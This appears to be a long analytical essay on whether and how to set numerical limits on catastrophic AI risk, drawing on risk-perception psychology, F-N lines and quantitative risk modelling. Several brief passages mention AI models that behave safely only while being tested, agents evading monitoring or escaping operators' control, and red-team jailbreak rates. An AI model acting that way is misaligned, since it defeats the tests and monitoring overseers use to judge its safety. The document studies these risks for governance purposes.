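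The ambiguity grows when an argument has several steps. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe and pervasive misalignment that its tests missed, and "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a resulting catastrophe. Suppose that such a model would cause a catastrophe unless the safeguards stopped it, and that two people read these words differently:

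| | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| "Very unlikely" to be misaligned | 5% | 0.1% |
| "Somewhat likely" that safeguards work | 60% | 75% |
| Implied risk of catastrophe | 2% | 0.025% |

Both readings are defensible, and the first implies 80 times as much risk as the second. Both people could accept everything in the report and still disagree about whether to release the model.

Experts with access to the same evidence can also disagree. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic gave the reviewers some unpublished material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim. The risk could still have been very low, but without numbers, it is hard to see whether experts disagree by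 a factor of two or a factor of a thousand.

### When insiders expect a 10% chance of extinction

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, said publicly that the odds of human extinction within a decade were above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* points out that other prominent people in the field have given similar figures for years. Elon Musk, whose company develops Grok, has put the risk as high as 20%. Amodei has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and both men's companies continue to develop AI.

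A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% per year, roughly 100 times the risk of death that the UK nuclear regulator calls unacceptable for a member of the public. If behaviour reveals what people accept, as Starr assumed, the developers seem to have accepted a very high risk.

For a single company, that conclusion doesn't follow. Hubinger's estimate covers every developer and systems that nobody has built yet, so the relevant figure is how much the total would change if Anthropic stopped. With invented numbers:

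| What the company believes about its own work | Total risk if it continues | Total risk if it stops | Risk it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its safety research outweighs the harm | 10% | 10.5% | −0.5 points |
| It speeds up a dangerous race | 10% | 9% | +1 point |

In the first row, the company would be reducing the danger, so its decision to continue would not reveal how much risk it tolerates. In the second, it would be adding about 82 million expected deaths. Outsiders can't tell from the company's behaviour which row its leaders believe is accurate, and the leaders have obvious reasons to prefer the first.

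Hubinger's estimate is also not company policy. Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on releases, and neither has to adopt an employee's estimate. Someone who thinks the danger is great may stay at a company because he hopes to reduce it. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation prompted Hubinger's statement, accused the labs of "gambling with our lives" and left. The figure is also imprecise. Axios notes that researchers may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

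Amodei's estimate matters more because he approves the releases. "Really, really badly" may include outcomes far short of extinction. Still, someone who believes in a 25% chance of disaster and carries on must think either that his company adds little to the risk or that the benefits are worth it. Anthropic's policy allows for both arguments but relies heavily on the first. The company promises to delay until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon.

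As with baselines that include competitors' expected models, every developer can reason the same way, and the world could end up with a 10% risk that no company decided was acceptable.

### A limit that outsiders cannot inspect

When a company relies on professional judgement, its limit on risk exists only in the minds of a few executives. The limit can rise from one release to the next without anyone else noticing, and the executives may not notice either.

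If a company states its limit, critics can argue that 1 in 1,000 is too much risk, or that the company has underestimated the risk of a particular model. If it says only that the risk is "acceptable", critics can't tell which of these they disagree with. The people who face the risk also can't meaningfully give or refuse consent, because they don't know what they would be consenting to.

People trust professional judgement in other fields. An engineer can approve a bridge without giving the public a probability of collapse. But engineers have licences they can lose, detailed codes to follow, and a long record of bridges that stood or fell. AI developers have no comparable record for catastrophes, and they wrote most of their codes themselves. Outside review can fill some of the gap, but Anthropic requires a full external review only when a report both covers models that pass the company's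 threshold for automated research and leaves out important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

Companies could make their judgement easier to inspect without agreeing to a fixed limit. With each model release, they could publish their estimated probability of catastrophe, as a range if necessary. An estimate such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 over the next year" would leave the decision with the experts, but it would let readers compare one release with the next and with the risks that other industries are allowed to impose. After several releases, outsiders could see roughly how much risk each company accepts. Developers would probably worry that such a figure could be used against them in court, which may be one reason they prefer words like "low".

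## Should dreaded, unfamiliar and mass-casualty risks face stricter limits?

Even if every AI company published a probability of catastrophe that people could compare with the risks of driving or nuclear power, many would object that two dangers with the same expected number of deaths aren't equally acceptable. They would consider a pandemic that began with an AI model's help worse than the same number of deaths on the roads. The Dutch limit on the probability of industrial accidents, which falls a hundredfold for each tenfold rise in deaths, reflects a similar judgement.

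The case for stricter limits combines the claims that people worry more about dreaded, unfamiliar and mass-casualty risks than about others, that they want stricter limits on these risks, and that governments have good reason to set them. None of these claims follows from another. Someone who is terrified of flying may think airlines already spend enough on safety, and a popular limit may cause more deaths than it prevents.

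### How psychologists measured dread

In the 1978 survey, League members also rated each of the 30 hazards on seven-point scales for nine characteristics. These were how voluntary, controllable, new and dreaded the risk is, how immediate death is, how well scientists and the people exposed to it each understand it, whether it kills many people at once, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

Many of these ratings overlap. Slovic and colleagues explain that people who call a hazard voluntary also tend to call it controllable and well known. They therefore used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying scores that can roughly reproduce a longer list. For example, two scores for verbal and mathematical ability might summarise a pupil's marks in ten subjects.

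Two factors did most of the work. A dread risk feels uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and potentially catastrophic. An unknown risk feels new, unobservable, delayed or poorly understood by science. A hazard can score high on either, both or neither, as these examples from Slovic and colleagues show:

| | Less dreaded | More dreaded |
|---|---|---|
| **Better known** | Bicycles, power mowers, cars | Dams, coal mining, commercial aviation |
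| **Less known** | Microwave ovens, antibiotics | Nuclear reactors, DNA technology |

Dread mattered most in laypeople's judgements of risk. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier they thought it was, whereas experts' judgements mostly followed the expected number of deaths per year.

Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, looked for the sources of dread in a larger set of ratings, from 175 people judging 90 hazards. The strongest predictor was a threat to future generations. Immediate effects and the potential for catastrophe also raised dread, while pleasure and economic benefits lowered it. Expected deaths made almost no difference. Voluntariness, which Starr had thought important, also made almost no difference once the analysis accounted for the other features. A developer could therefore halve the expected deaths from its models and find that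 people dreaded the models as much as before.

### The 2016 replication

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 survey with the same 30 hazards. They recruited Americans online in 2013 and kept the answers of the 75 who passed attention checks. These participants ranked the hazards by risk in much the same order as the League members had, with a correlation of 0.83. Two factors again explained most of the variation in the nine ratings (84%).

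Dread explained 37% of the variation, up from 21% in 1978, while the unknown factor's share fell from 59% to 47%. Nuclear power was still the most dreaded item but no longer seemed especially mysterious, ranking tenth on the unknown factor.

The factors are less stable than these totals suggest. Lack of control and involuntary exposure both belonged mainly to the unknown factor in 1978. In 2013, lack of control belonged mainly to dread, and involuntary exposure was split almost evenly between the two factors. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) examined Americans' views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each, and found that lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor in half of these cases. Catastrophic impact, fatality and the feeling of dread always belonged to the same factor.

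The factors also describe average ratings of hazards better than individual ones. In *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, Sokolowska and Rey (2025) surveyed 382 people about 24 activities, nine of which reflected newer concerns such as global warming and fake news. The two factors appeared clearly in the averages but had only modest support in individuals' answers.

### Where AI falls on the scales

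An AI catastrophe seems to have every feature of a dread risk and most features of an unknown risk. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) describes AI as high in novelty and low in perceived control, but bases this on theory rather than measurements.

Most studies of attitudes to AI have asked about other things. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, which borrows from the earlier research on hazards, asked how risky an error by AI would be in various tasks. The average rating was 72 for medical diagnosis and 25 for composing a song. *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* (Dolan, 2025) reports that people rated AI in warfare and in life-and-death decisions as highly risky. These differences show that "AI" is too broad a category to have one position on the scales, just as "radiation" is too broad for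 nuclear reactors and X-rays to share a score.

Some evidence suggests that AI worries people because they can't foresee what it will do. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* found that Americans' strongest concern was unintended consequences. Their views did not improve between 2024 and 2025, even though more of them were using AI. This suggests that novelty is not the whole problem, although a year may be too short for growing familiarity to change people's views.

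Other results fit the theory less well, because if dread were all that mattered, extinction should have ranked first. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 participants, who were much more concerned about AI's immediate harms than about threats to humanity's existence. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising them.

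One explanation is that "concern" combines how terrible an outcome would be with how likely it seems. A person may dread extinction more than losing her job but worry more about her job because she thinks extinction is far-fetched. The original scales mostly separate the two by asking what a hazard is like and what happens if something goes wrong. Until researchers use those scales to study specific AI disasters, the claim that people especially dread them is plausible but unproven.

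### Whether fear leads to a demand for stricter limits

Slovic and colleagues found that the more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted its risk reduced and the more they favoured strict regulation to achieve this. That is direct evidence of a demand for stricter limits. But Fox-Glassman and Weber also asked how much safer each activity should be, and the pattern largely disappeared:

| Activity | Dread (1 to 7) | Perceived risk | Change that people wanted |
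|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 5.3 | 64 | 2.5 to 2.7 times safer |
| Commercial aviation | 4.5 | 34 | Could be 1.3 to 1.4 times riskier |
| Handguns | 4.4 | 77 | Almost none |
| Motor vehicles | 2.6 | 50 | 4.7 to 7.9 times safer |
| Skiing | 2.2 | 29 | 7.1 to 12.1 times safer |

The ranges cover two groups, one that had first judged the activities' risks and one that had first judged their benefits. Dread did not significantly predict the level of risk people called acceptable. In 1978, people had wanted larger cuts in the risks they rated highest and had tended to accept more risk from more beneficial activities, but both patterns had also disappeared.

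The answers may be unreliable, since it would be surprising if Americans thought skiing needed more improvement than nuclear power. The groups had only 33 and 42 members, and the task took about an hour and a half. The replication still removes much of the support for assuming that dread affects the limits people want, but given these weaknesses it doesn't prove that dread has no effect.

People's willingness to pay is a better test, because they have to give something up. *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety* (Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes, 1995) found that people valued preventing a death on the London Underground about 50% more than preventing one on the roads. The premium came from the setting, in which passengers have less control than drivers. The study found no additional premium for accidents that kill many people at once.

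### One coin or a thousand

That result makes more sense after separating two things that "catastrophe aversion" can mean. Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, compares three risks to a group of 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths is one in each case:

| Risk | How it works | Chance that anyone dies | Average deaths if anyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Each person separately faces a 1 in 1,000 risk | 63% | 1.6 |
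| B | There is a 1 in 10 chance that everyone faces a 1 in 100 risk | 10% | 10 |
| C | There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone dies | 0.1% | 1,000 |

Heart disease resembles A, and a release of radioactive material in a city resembles B. An AI catastrophe would fall between B and C, because a hidden fault in one widely used model could endanger everyone at once.

A standard cost-benefit analysis treats all three the same. Each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, so at $14.2 million per statistical life, each should be willing to pay about $14,200 to remove it. The analysis assumes that people care only about their own odds of survival. Linnerooth-Buyer gives two reasons why someone might still prefer A. She may dislike large numbers of deaths, or she may prefer her own coin toss to a single toss for the whole group.

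The two preferences face different objections. Aversion to large numbers of deaths seems to imply that people matter more if they die together. Aversion to a shared coin toss doesn't have that problem, but critics often call it irrational because each person's odds are the same. The Underground study supports something like the second preference, a dislike of danger outside one's control, but not the first.

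Christoph Rheinberger (2010) tested aversion to large death tolls more directly in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*. Laypeople and hazard experts evaluated prospects involving one to 100 deaths, and neither group gave extra weight to the larger accidents. Preferring C to A is not absurd either, because C offers a 99.9% chance that nobody dies, while under A somebody probably will.

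Slovic and colleagues found evidence that people's reactions to an accident depend on more than the death toll. They asked 21 women to judge ten invented accidents. The suffering the women attributed to each accident depended on how many people it killed. But how much it would worry them, and how much effort and money they thought society should spend on preventing another, depended on what the accident revealed about the risk of similar ones. For example, a crash caused by a badly designed steering system suggests that every vehicle of that model is dangerous, while people learn little about other buses from one that skids on ice.

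In a second study, 78 students considered accidents that killed one or two people in each of 30 activities. Their ratings of an accident's seriousness correlated at 0.94 with their ratings of how strong a warning it gave, and the strongest warnings came from activities that were both dreaded and unknown. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant fits this pattern, since it killed nobody immediately but led to stricter rules and higher costs for reactors around the world. Slovic and colleagues concluded that governments should not base policy on formulas that use only the number of deaths. By the same logic, if an AI agent escaped its operators' control and killed two people, the public might reasonably treat this as more serious than a coach crash that killed 20.

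The experiments thus suggest that people give moderately more weight to dangers they can't control and worry a lot about accidents that reveal a wider problem. They don't suggest that people generally want regulators to treat 100 deaths at once as much worse than 100 separate deaths. But the experiments covered familiar hazards and fairly small accidents, so we can't infer from them how people would judge a million deaths or the loss of a whole country.

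### How an F-N line contradicts itself

Even if people were strongly averse to large accidents, an F-N line would be a poor way to express that aversion. Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander (1997) argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that these lines conflict with expected-utility reasoning, which gives each outcome a fixed value and underlies formal decision analysis.

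A small example shows the problem. Over 100 million years, the Dutch line allows an average of at most 1,000 accidents that kill 10 people or more, including at most 10 that kill 100 or more. Suppose that three plants provide the same benefits and have these expected records over that period:

| Plant | Accidents that kill 10 | Accidents that kill 100 | Total deaths | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
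| X | 900 | 9 | 9,900 | Passes |
| Y | 0 | 11 | 1,100 | Fails |
| Z | 1,100 | 0 | 11,000 | Fails |

Plant Y has two more large accidents than X, but none of X's 900 small ones. To prefer X, a regulator would have to think one large accident is more than 450 times as bad as a small one.

Plant Z has 200 more small accidents than X but avoids all nine large ones. To prefer X to Z, the regulator would have to think a large accident is less than about 22 times as bad as a small one. These two conditions can't both be true, so no fixed view of how bad the accidents are can justify accepting X while rejecting the other two.

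The contradiction arises because the line sets a separate limit for each size of accident, with no limit on the total, so a gentler slope wouldn't fix it. A plant can reach the limit at every size and still pass, while another fails because it slightly exceeds the limit at one size and causes no other harm.

A regulator who dislikes large accidents could avoid the contradiction by limiting a total that gives them extra weight. The Dutch slope suggests that an accident with ten times as many deaths should count as 100 times as bad. With that weighting, X scores the equivalent of 1,800 small accidents, and the other two plants score 1,100 each. The line therefore accepts only X, which is the worst of the three even for a regulator as averse to large accidents as the slope implies.

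A weighted total would also make the size of the weight explicit. Under the Dutch weighting, one expected death in a disaster that kills 1,000 counts as much as 100 expected deaths in accidents that kill 10. The premium for Underground deaths was 50%, and it was unrelated to the size of the accident. Officials may have had good reasons to choose such a steep weighting, but these experiments provide little evidence that the public wanted it.

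### Should fear count?

One argument against stricter limits for dreaded risks is that the money could save more lives if spent on ordinary ones. Linnerooth-Buyer notes that in the United States, risks that kill people individually, such as heart disease and smoking, rank 100 to 1,000 times higher than hurricanes, plane crashes and nuclear accidents. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion either on a dreaded risk, which would save 100 people, or on an ordinary one, which would save 200. If it gives lives saved from the dreaded risk 50% more weight, the first option counts as 150 lives and it should still choose the second. With the hundredfold weight described above, it should choose the first even if that saved only three people.

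Sarah Lichtenstein, one of the psychologists behind the 1978 survey, was among those who found this hard to defend. In a later paper that Linnerooth-Buyer quotes, Lichtenstein and her colleagues found it more compelling that officials have a moral obligation "to save as many lives as possible". On that view, officials can use research on dread to understand public reactions, but not to decide what to do.

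Ratings of risk also partly reflect things other than risk. *Risky therefore not beneficial* (2021) replicated an earlier finding that people who judge a technology to be risky tend to judge it less beneficial, and found some evidence that this link can depend on a person's passing mood. Sokolowska and Rey found the same inverse relationship, and it was very strong. But many risky technologies are highly beneficial, which is why they are still in use.

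Gregory and Mendelsohn concluded that when people rate a risk, they give a "net" rating, with some of the benefits already subtracted. If a regulator set a stricter limit because people dread AI, and then weighed AI's benefits against its risks, it would count some of those benefits twice.

Fear of a risk may reflect more than ignorance. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) revisits the well-known claim that people misjudge how common dramatic causes of death are, and argues that the bias is in the media, not in people's minds. *High impact low probability events*, a review of research on rare disasters, notes that laypeople consider control, catastrophe and future generations as well as deaths, and likewise rejects the idea that they are simply irrational.

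Each of those features can matter morally without anyone feeling afraid:

- **Control.** A careful driver can lower her own risk, but a careful person can do almost nothing about an engineered pandemic. Only the developer or the government can protect her, so they have a stronger duty to do so.
- **Fairness.** Most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill have no share in the company's profits, and some have never used its products.
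- **Irreversibility.** A threat to future generations affects people who can't object, and nobody can compensate them afterwards.
- **Warning value.** A small accident can show that engineers have misunderstood a whole technology, which means that the true risk is higher than they thought.

These are good reasons to be stricter about some risks, but they support giving weight to the features of those risks, not to the fear they provoke. A regulator can give extra weight to losses that fall on non-users, or require compensation for them, without measuring how frightened people are. This also protects people from risks that are unfair but provoke little fear. Asbestos kills people one at a time, years after exposure, so it is less dramatic than a plane crash, but many of its victims had no more control over the danger than the plane's passengers.

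Fear is itself a harm. If a billion people would each pay $1 a year to stop worrying about AI, ending their worry is worth $1 billion a year, and a cost-benefit analysis should include that. But lowering the risk may not be a very effective way to reduce worry, because the number of expected deaths barely affects dread. Honest reporting or a regulator people trust might do more.

### When unfamiliarity is a reason for caution

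Unfamiliarity raises a different issue because it can be temporary. Linnerooth-Buyer borrows an example about two medicines from the economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser. The first has a known 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of causing cancer. The second has a 90% chance of carrying no risk and a 10% chance of carrying a 1 in 100 yearly risk. Either medicine is expected to cause one cancer per year among 1,000 patients.

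The two medicines are equally good on expected harm alone, but doctors could learn more about the second. If a trial showed whether it was safe, they could use it freely if it was and drop it if it wasn't, so there would be a 90% chance of getting the benefit with no cancers. A trial of the first medicine wouldn't help, because doctors already know its risk.

This justifies a stricter limit on the unfamiliar medicine until the trial is over, even for someone with no aversion to the unknown. The same reasoning supports releasing an unfamiliar AI model to a small group first, but only if the early stage can reveal the danger. A limited release might show how often users get past the safeguards, but it might reveal nothing about a model that behaves well until it has enough power to cause serious harm. In that case, waiting has no such advantage unless researchers use the time to develop better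 tests.

### Many deaths and no recovery

An F-N graph puts extinction, with 8.2 billion deaths, at the far end of the same line as a gas explosion. The death count doesn't reflect most of what makes extinction different. Survivors of a disaster that killed 820 million people could rebuild, have children and make sure that nobody repeated the mistake, but extinction would leave nobody to do these things.

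A person can reject catastrophe aversion and still want a much stricter limit on extinction risk. Suppose she gives every death equal weight, whether people die together or separately. Extinction kills ten times as many people as a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, but it also prevents every later generation from existing. If she values those generations, she will consider extinction far more than ten times as bad.

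The two ideas support different limits. Humanity would recover from an AI-assisted attack that killed 1,000 people, so arguments about the end of civilisation give no reason to treat those deaths as worse than 1,000 separate ones. Rheinberger's participants considered at most 100 deaths, so their answers are not evidence against an extremely strict limit on extinction risk. Jones concedes that many people would find a 10% chance of everyone dying much worse than the certain death of 10% of people, but that view could reflect either idea.

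Some unrecoverable outcomes might not involve many deaths. If AI systems permanently took over the institutions by which people govern themselves, and treated people fairly well, the event might not appear on an F-N graph. A separate limit for outcomes from which society can't recover, with its own justification, would make more sense than extending a line drawn for industrial accidents. It would be hard to decide which outcomes it should cover. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed at least a third of its people, but modern cities depend on electricity, medicine and food supplies that a comparable loss of life could destroy.

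### Evidence that could settle these disputes

To find out whether people especially dread AI, researchers could ask them to rate specific AI hazards on the nine scales, alongside nuclear power, aviation and driving. The hazards should include a wrong diagnosis by a chatbot, an AI-assisted pandemic and a permanent loss of control, because an average for "AI" would hide the differences between them. Participants should also say how likely they think each event is. If they rated loss of control as dreadful but very improbable, that would explain why existential risk ranks so low in studies of concern. The samples would have to be large enough to compare individuals and countries, and the survey would have to be repeated as people became more familiar with AI.

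Choice experiments could show whether people want stricter limits. Participants would choose between safety programmes that differ in cost, expected deaths, deaths per event, how much control victims have and who benefits. Varying these separately would show how much people would give up for each. The programmes should cover events from ten deaths to extinction, and some should differ only in whether society recovers. A premium that stayed near 50% for recoverable disasters of every size would count against steep F-N lines. A large jump in the premium at extinction would support a separate limit for extinction.

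No survey can establish that governments should comply, but some of that dispute is factual. Economists could compare the indirect costs of dreaded and ordinary accidents that killed similar numbers of people, to see whether death counts leave out as much harm as Three Mile Island suggests. They could also trace where the money for strict limits came from, since the argument about larger killers is strong only if governments would otherwise have spent that money on saving more lives. Historians and engineers could study how much damage a modern society can absorb before it stops recovering. People who accepted all of these findings could still disagree about whether every life counts the same however it ends, or whether people are entitled to more protection from dangers they can't escape.

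## Can a numerical limit work when the probability is so uncertain?

However strict a limit society sets on the risk of pandemics or extinction, someone has to check whether a model meets it. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1 million per year. An expert who puts the model's risk at 1 in 10 million would approve its release, while one who puts it at 1 in 10,000 would call it 100 times too dangerous. If experts disagree by that much, the choice of expert decides whether the model is released, and the limit seems meaningless.

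### How far apart the estimates are

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons, then revise their answers. The experts' average estimates gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carry on as they are. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. Even with "pragmatic" precautions, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

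Forecasting tournaments have produced figures between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same date, so the highest Delphi figure is roughly 60 to 2,000 times higher. Much of the gap comes from different definitions of catastrophe. The Delphi study included any event that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy, whereas one of the tournaments required about 800 million deaths. Hurricane Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people but would meet the Delphi definition because its losses exceeded $100 billion.

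Some of the gap is probably real disagreement. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do, and that people who worry about AI may have been more eager to take part. Their experts also disagreed most about catastrophic outcomes. The published range for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, doesn't show this disagreement because it describes uncertainty about the panel's average, not the spread of individual answers.

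Disagreement about the probability matters only if the estimates fall on both sides of the limit. The tournaments' lowest figure, 0.01%, is 1 in 100,000 per year even when spread over ten years, which is ten times a limit of one in a million. People whose estimates differ by a factor of 2,000 could therefore agree that AI as a whole exceeds that limit. Agreeing about a single release would be much harder, because each release adds only a small and disputed share of the total.

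### Breaking an attack into steps

A single figure for catastrophe gives little idea of why people disagree. Risk models break the path to harm into steps and estimate each one. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report led by SaferAI, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies four quantities:

> attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

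An attacker has to get through several steps in order, such as breaking in and avoiding detection, so the chance of success is itself a product of the chances of passing each step after the one before. Suppose 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, with a 60% chance of getting through each of five steps, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected damage is about $78 million a year. If AI raises the chance at each step to 70%, the expected damage more than doubles to about $168 million.

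Nine cybersecurity experts estimated such quantities for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies at several levels of AI ability, discussed their answers and then estimated again. Language models simulating experts gave estimates for all nine scenarios, in one round without discussion. The results suggested that the best AI of late 2025 increased the risk in seven scenarios, most in phishing. The estimated risk fell in the other two, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline and so left out some of the costliest outcomes.

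In the ransomware scenario, human and simulated experts' estimates of the chance of completing a step differed by only 6% on average. But the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Such gaps arise easily when estimates are multiplied. If one person's figure for each of the four quantities is twice another's, the result is 16 times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet.

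A commenter in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a LessWrong discussion of this work, suspects that asking experts directly about the outcome would do better. Nobody can tell yet, because researchers still lack a way to check either kind of estimate against real outcomes, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* lists as an unresolved problem. The model does at least show where people disagree. If they disagree about the number of attackers, police records might narrow the dispute.

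Cyberattacks are the easiest risk to quantify because they happen every day. SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also aims to cover biological weapons and loss of control. But Ziosi and colleagues point out that there are no relevant historical data on loss of control, and warn that numerical scores can create a false sense of precision. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) therefore asks assessors for a broad band, such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000", instead of an exact probability.

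### What a clean test result proves

Testing reduces this uncertainty less when harmful answers are rarer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a model that gives harmful answers to either 1% or 0.5% of dangerous prompts. After 458 prompts with no harmful answer, the odds that the true rate is the higher one fall tenfold. If the two possible rates are instead 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, a test with no harmful answers on 520 prompts, the size of one well-known benchmark, lowers those odds by only 23%.

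If testing is limited to 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't even halve the odds that the worse rate is the true one once that rate is below about 1 in 70,000. Even at that low rate, if would-be attackers made 70,000 attempts a year, about one would succeed.

Skilled testers can learn more from fewer attempts. If an attack breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, one failed attack divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. But testers must know both rates, and a model that can detect testing may behave safely only during tests.

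### When the argument itself is wrong

Suppose that a developer nevertheless produces a careful report that puts the yearly risk of catastrophe at 1 in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the probability only if the report's argument is sound. The full probability is

> P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

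Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that the risk would then be 1%. The possibility of a flaw alone adds 1/1,000 × 1/100, which brings the total risk to about 1 in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the figure in the report, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a mistake.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Physicists expected the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The Brookhaven collider ran for five years before anyone noticed a flaw in its safety argument.

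If the reported risk is 1 in a billion, almost any mistake that matters would mean the true risk is higher, because there is very little room for it to be lower. An estimate of 10% could well be too high, but correcting for possible mistakes hardly matters in that case.

The 1% figure is the weak point. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea how likely a disaster would be if the argument failed, so their formula is more useful for exposing overconfident estimates than for producing new ones. With the figures above, no single argument could show that a risk is below 1 in 100,000.

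Using several independent safety arguments can greatly reduce the estimated risk. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk falls to about 1 in 90 million. Two arguments that both assume an AI model isn't hiding its abilities are not independent, because both fail if that assumption is false. Ord and colleagues also suggest that opposing teams criticise each other's work, and that analysts check whether a risk model correctly predicts smaller and more common accidents.

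### What the incidents of 2026 can and can't show

In 2026, companies disclosed incidents involving AI agents that look like the smaller accidents that would make this check possible. Incidents already influence judgements expressed in words, since Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised one of its risk ratings in August.

Incidents are much harder to turn into a probability. Twenty incidents in a million agent tasks is a rate of 1 in 50,000, but twenty in 10 billion tasks is 1 in 500 million. A list of incidents doesn't give the number of tasks, and it includes only what companies noticed and chose to disclose. Ziosi and colleagues note that the public databases of AI incidents are voluntary. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses one of them, the OECD's record of incidents reported in the media, as part of its evidence that the pressure from AI risks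 is increasing. That may be true, but media reports also become more frequent when more people use AI or journalists take more interest in it.

Even with a complete count of near misses, we wouldn't know what fraction of them would turn into catastrophes. If there are 20 near misses a year, the annual risk of catastrophe is 2% if that fraction is 1 in 1,000, but 1 in 50,000 if it is 1 in a million. We can't tell from the record which is closer, because the recorded events are so much smaller than the ones risk thresholds are meant to cover. According to GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, a catastrophic cyberattack on the US power grid would have to black out about 100 million people for a week, about 10,000 times more disruption than any grid cyberattack has caused so far.

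Incidents are more useful for proving a safety argument wrong. If a developer predicts that its agents will evade monitoring less than once a decade and they do it twice in a year, the regulator should stop trusting that developer's other estimates. Learning more than this from incidents would require companies to report every incident, the number of tasks their agents performed, and which safeguard stopped each incident. The safeguard matters because an incident that got past three safeguards before the last one stopped it is much more worrying than one that the first stopped.

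### Four ways to use an unreliable number

The objection is strongest if an estimate alone decides whether a model is released. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until estimates improve. Their main proposal is for a company or regulator to set a risk threshold, then use a risk model to find the level of ability at which an AI model would exceed it. That level becomes the capability threshold, and evaluators test for it before each release.

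The invented limit is 1 in 100,000 added to the yearly probability of a biological attack. Suppose 50 people a year seriously attempt one, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of success without AI. A model that tripled each person's chance would reach the limit, so the capability threshold is a tripling of that chance. If 500 people a year make the attempt, the threshold falls to a 20% increase.

The uncertainty remains, but people can argue about it before any company has a finished model waiting for release. Analysts can also revise the threshold as they learn more. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes a similar approach for cyberattacks, using a network of linked probabilities instead of a single figure.

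A safety margin deals with the uncertainty more directly. If estimates are often ten times too low, a regulator can enforce a limit of 1 in 100,000 by requiring an estimate below 1 in a million. The EU's Code of Practice already calls for a margin, but Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often don't have one.

The margin has to be large when experts disagree, because high estimates dominate the average. Suppose that two equally credible experts put a risk at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million. If each has an even chance of being right, the probability is about 1 in 2,000, which is 50 times the limit of 1 in 100,000. Using the geometric mean of the two estimates instead would make the risk appear to just meet the limit. Averaging also gives a single alarmist a lot of influence, so a regulator would need some way to judge who is credible.

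Another approach is to put the burden of proof on the developer. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the result, and regulators compare it with a limit set beforehand. A developer who can't show that a model meets the limit has to find better evidence, restrict access or wait. Touzet and colleagues also found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probabilities with fixed rules, so none of them relies on an uncertain estimate alone.

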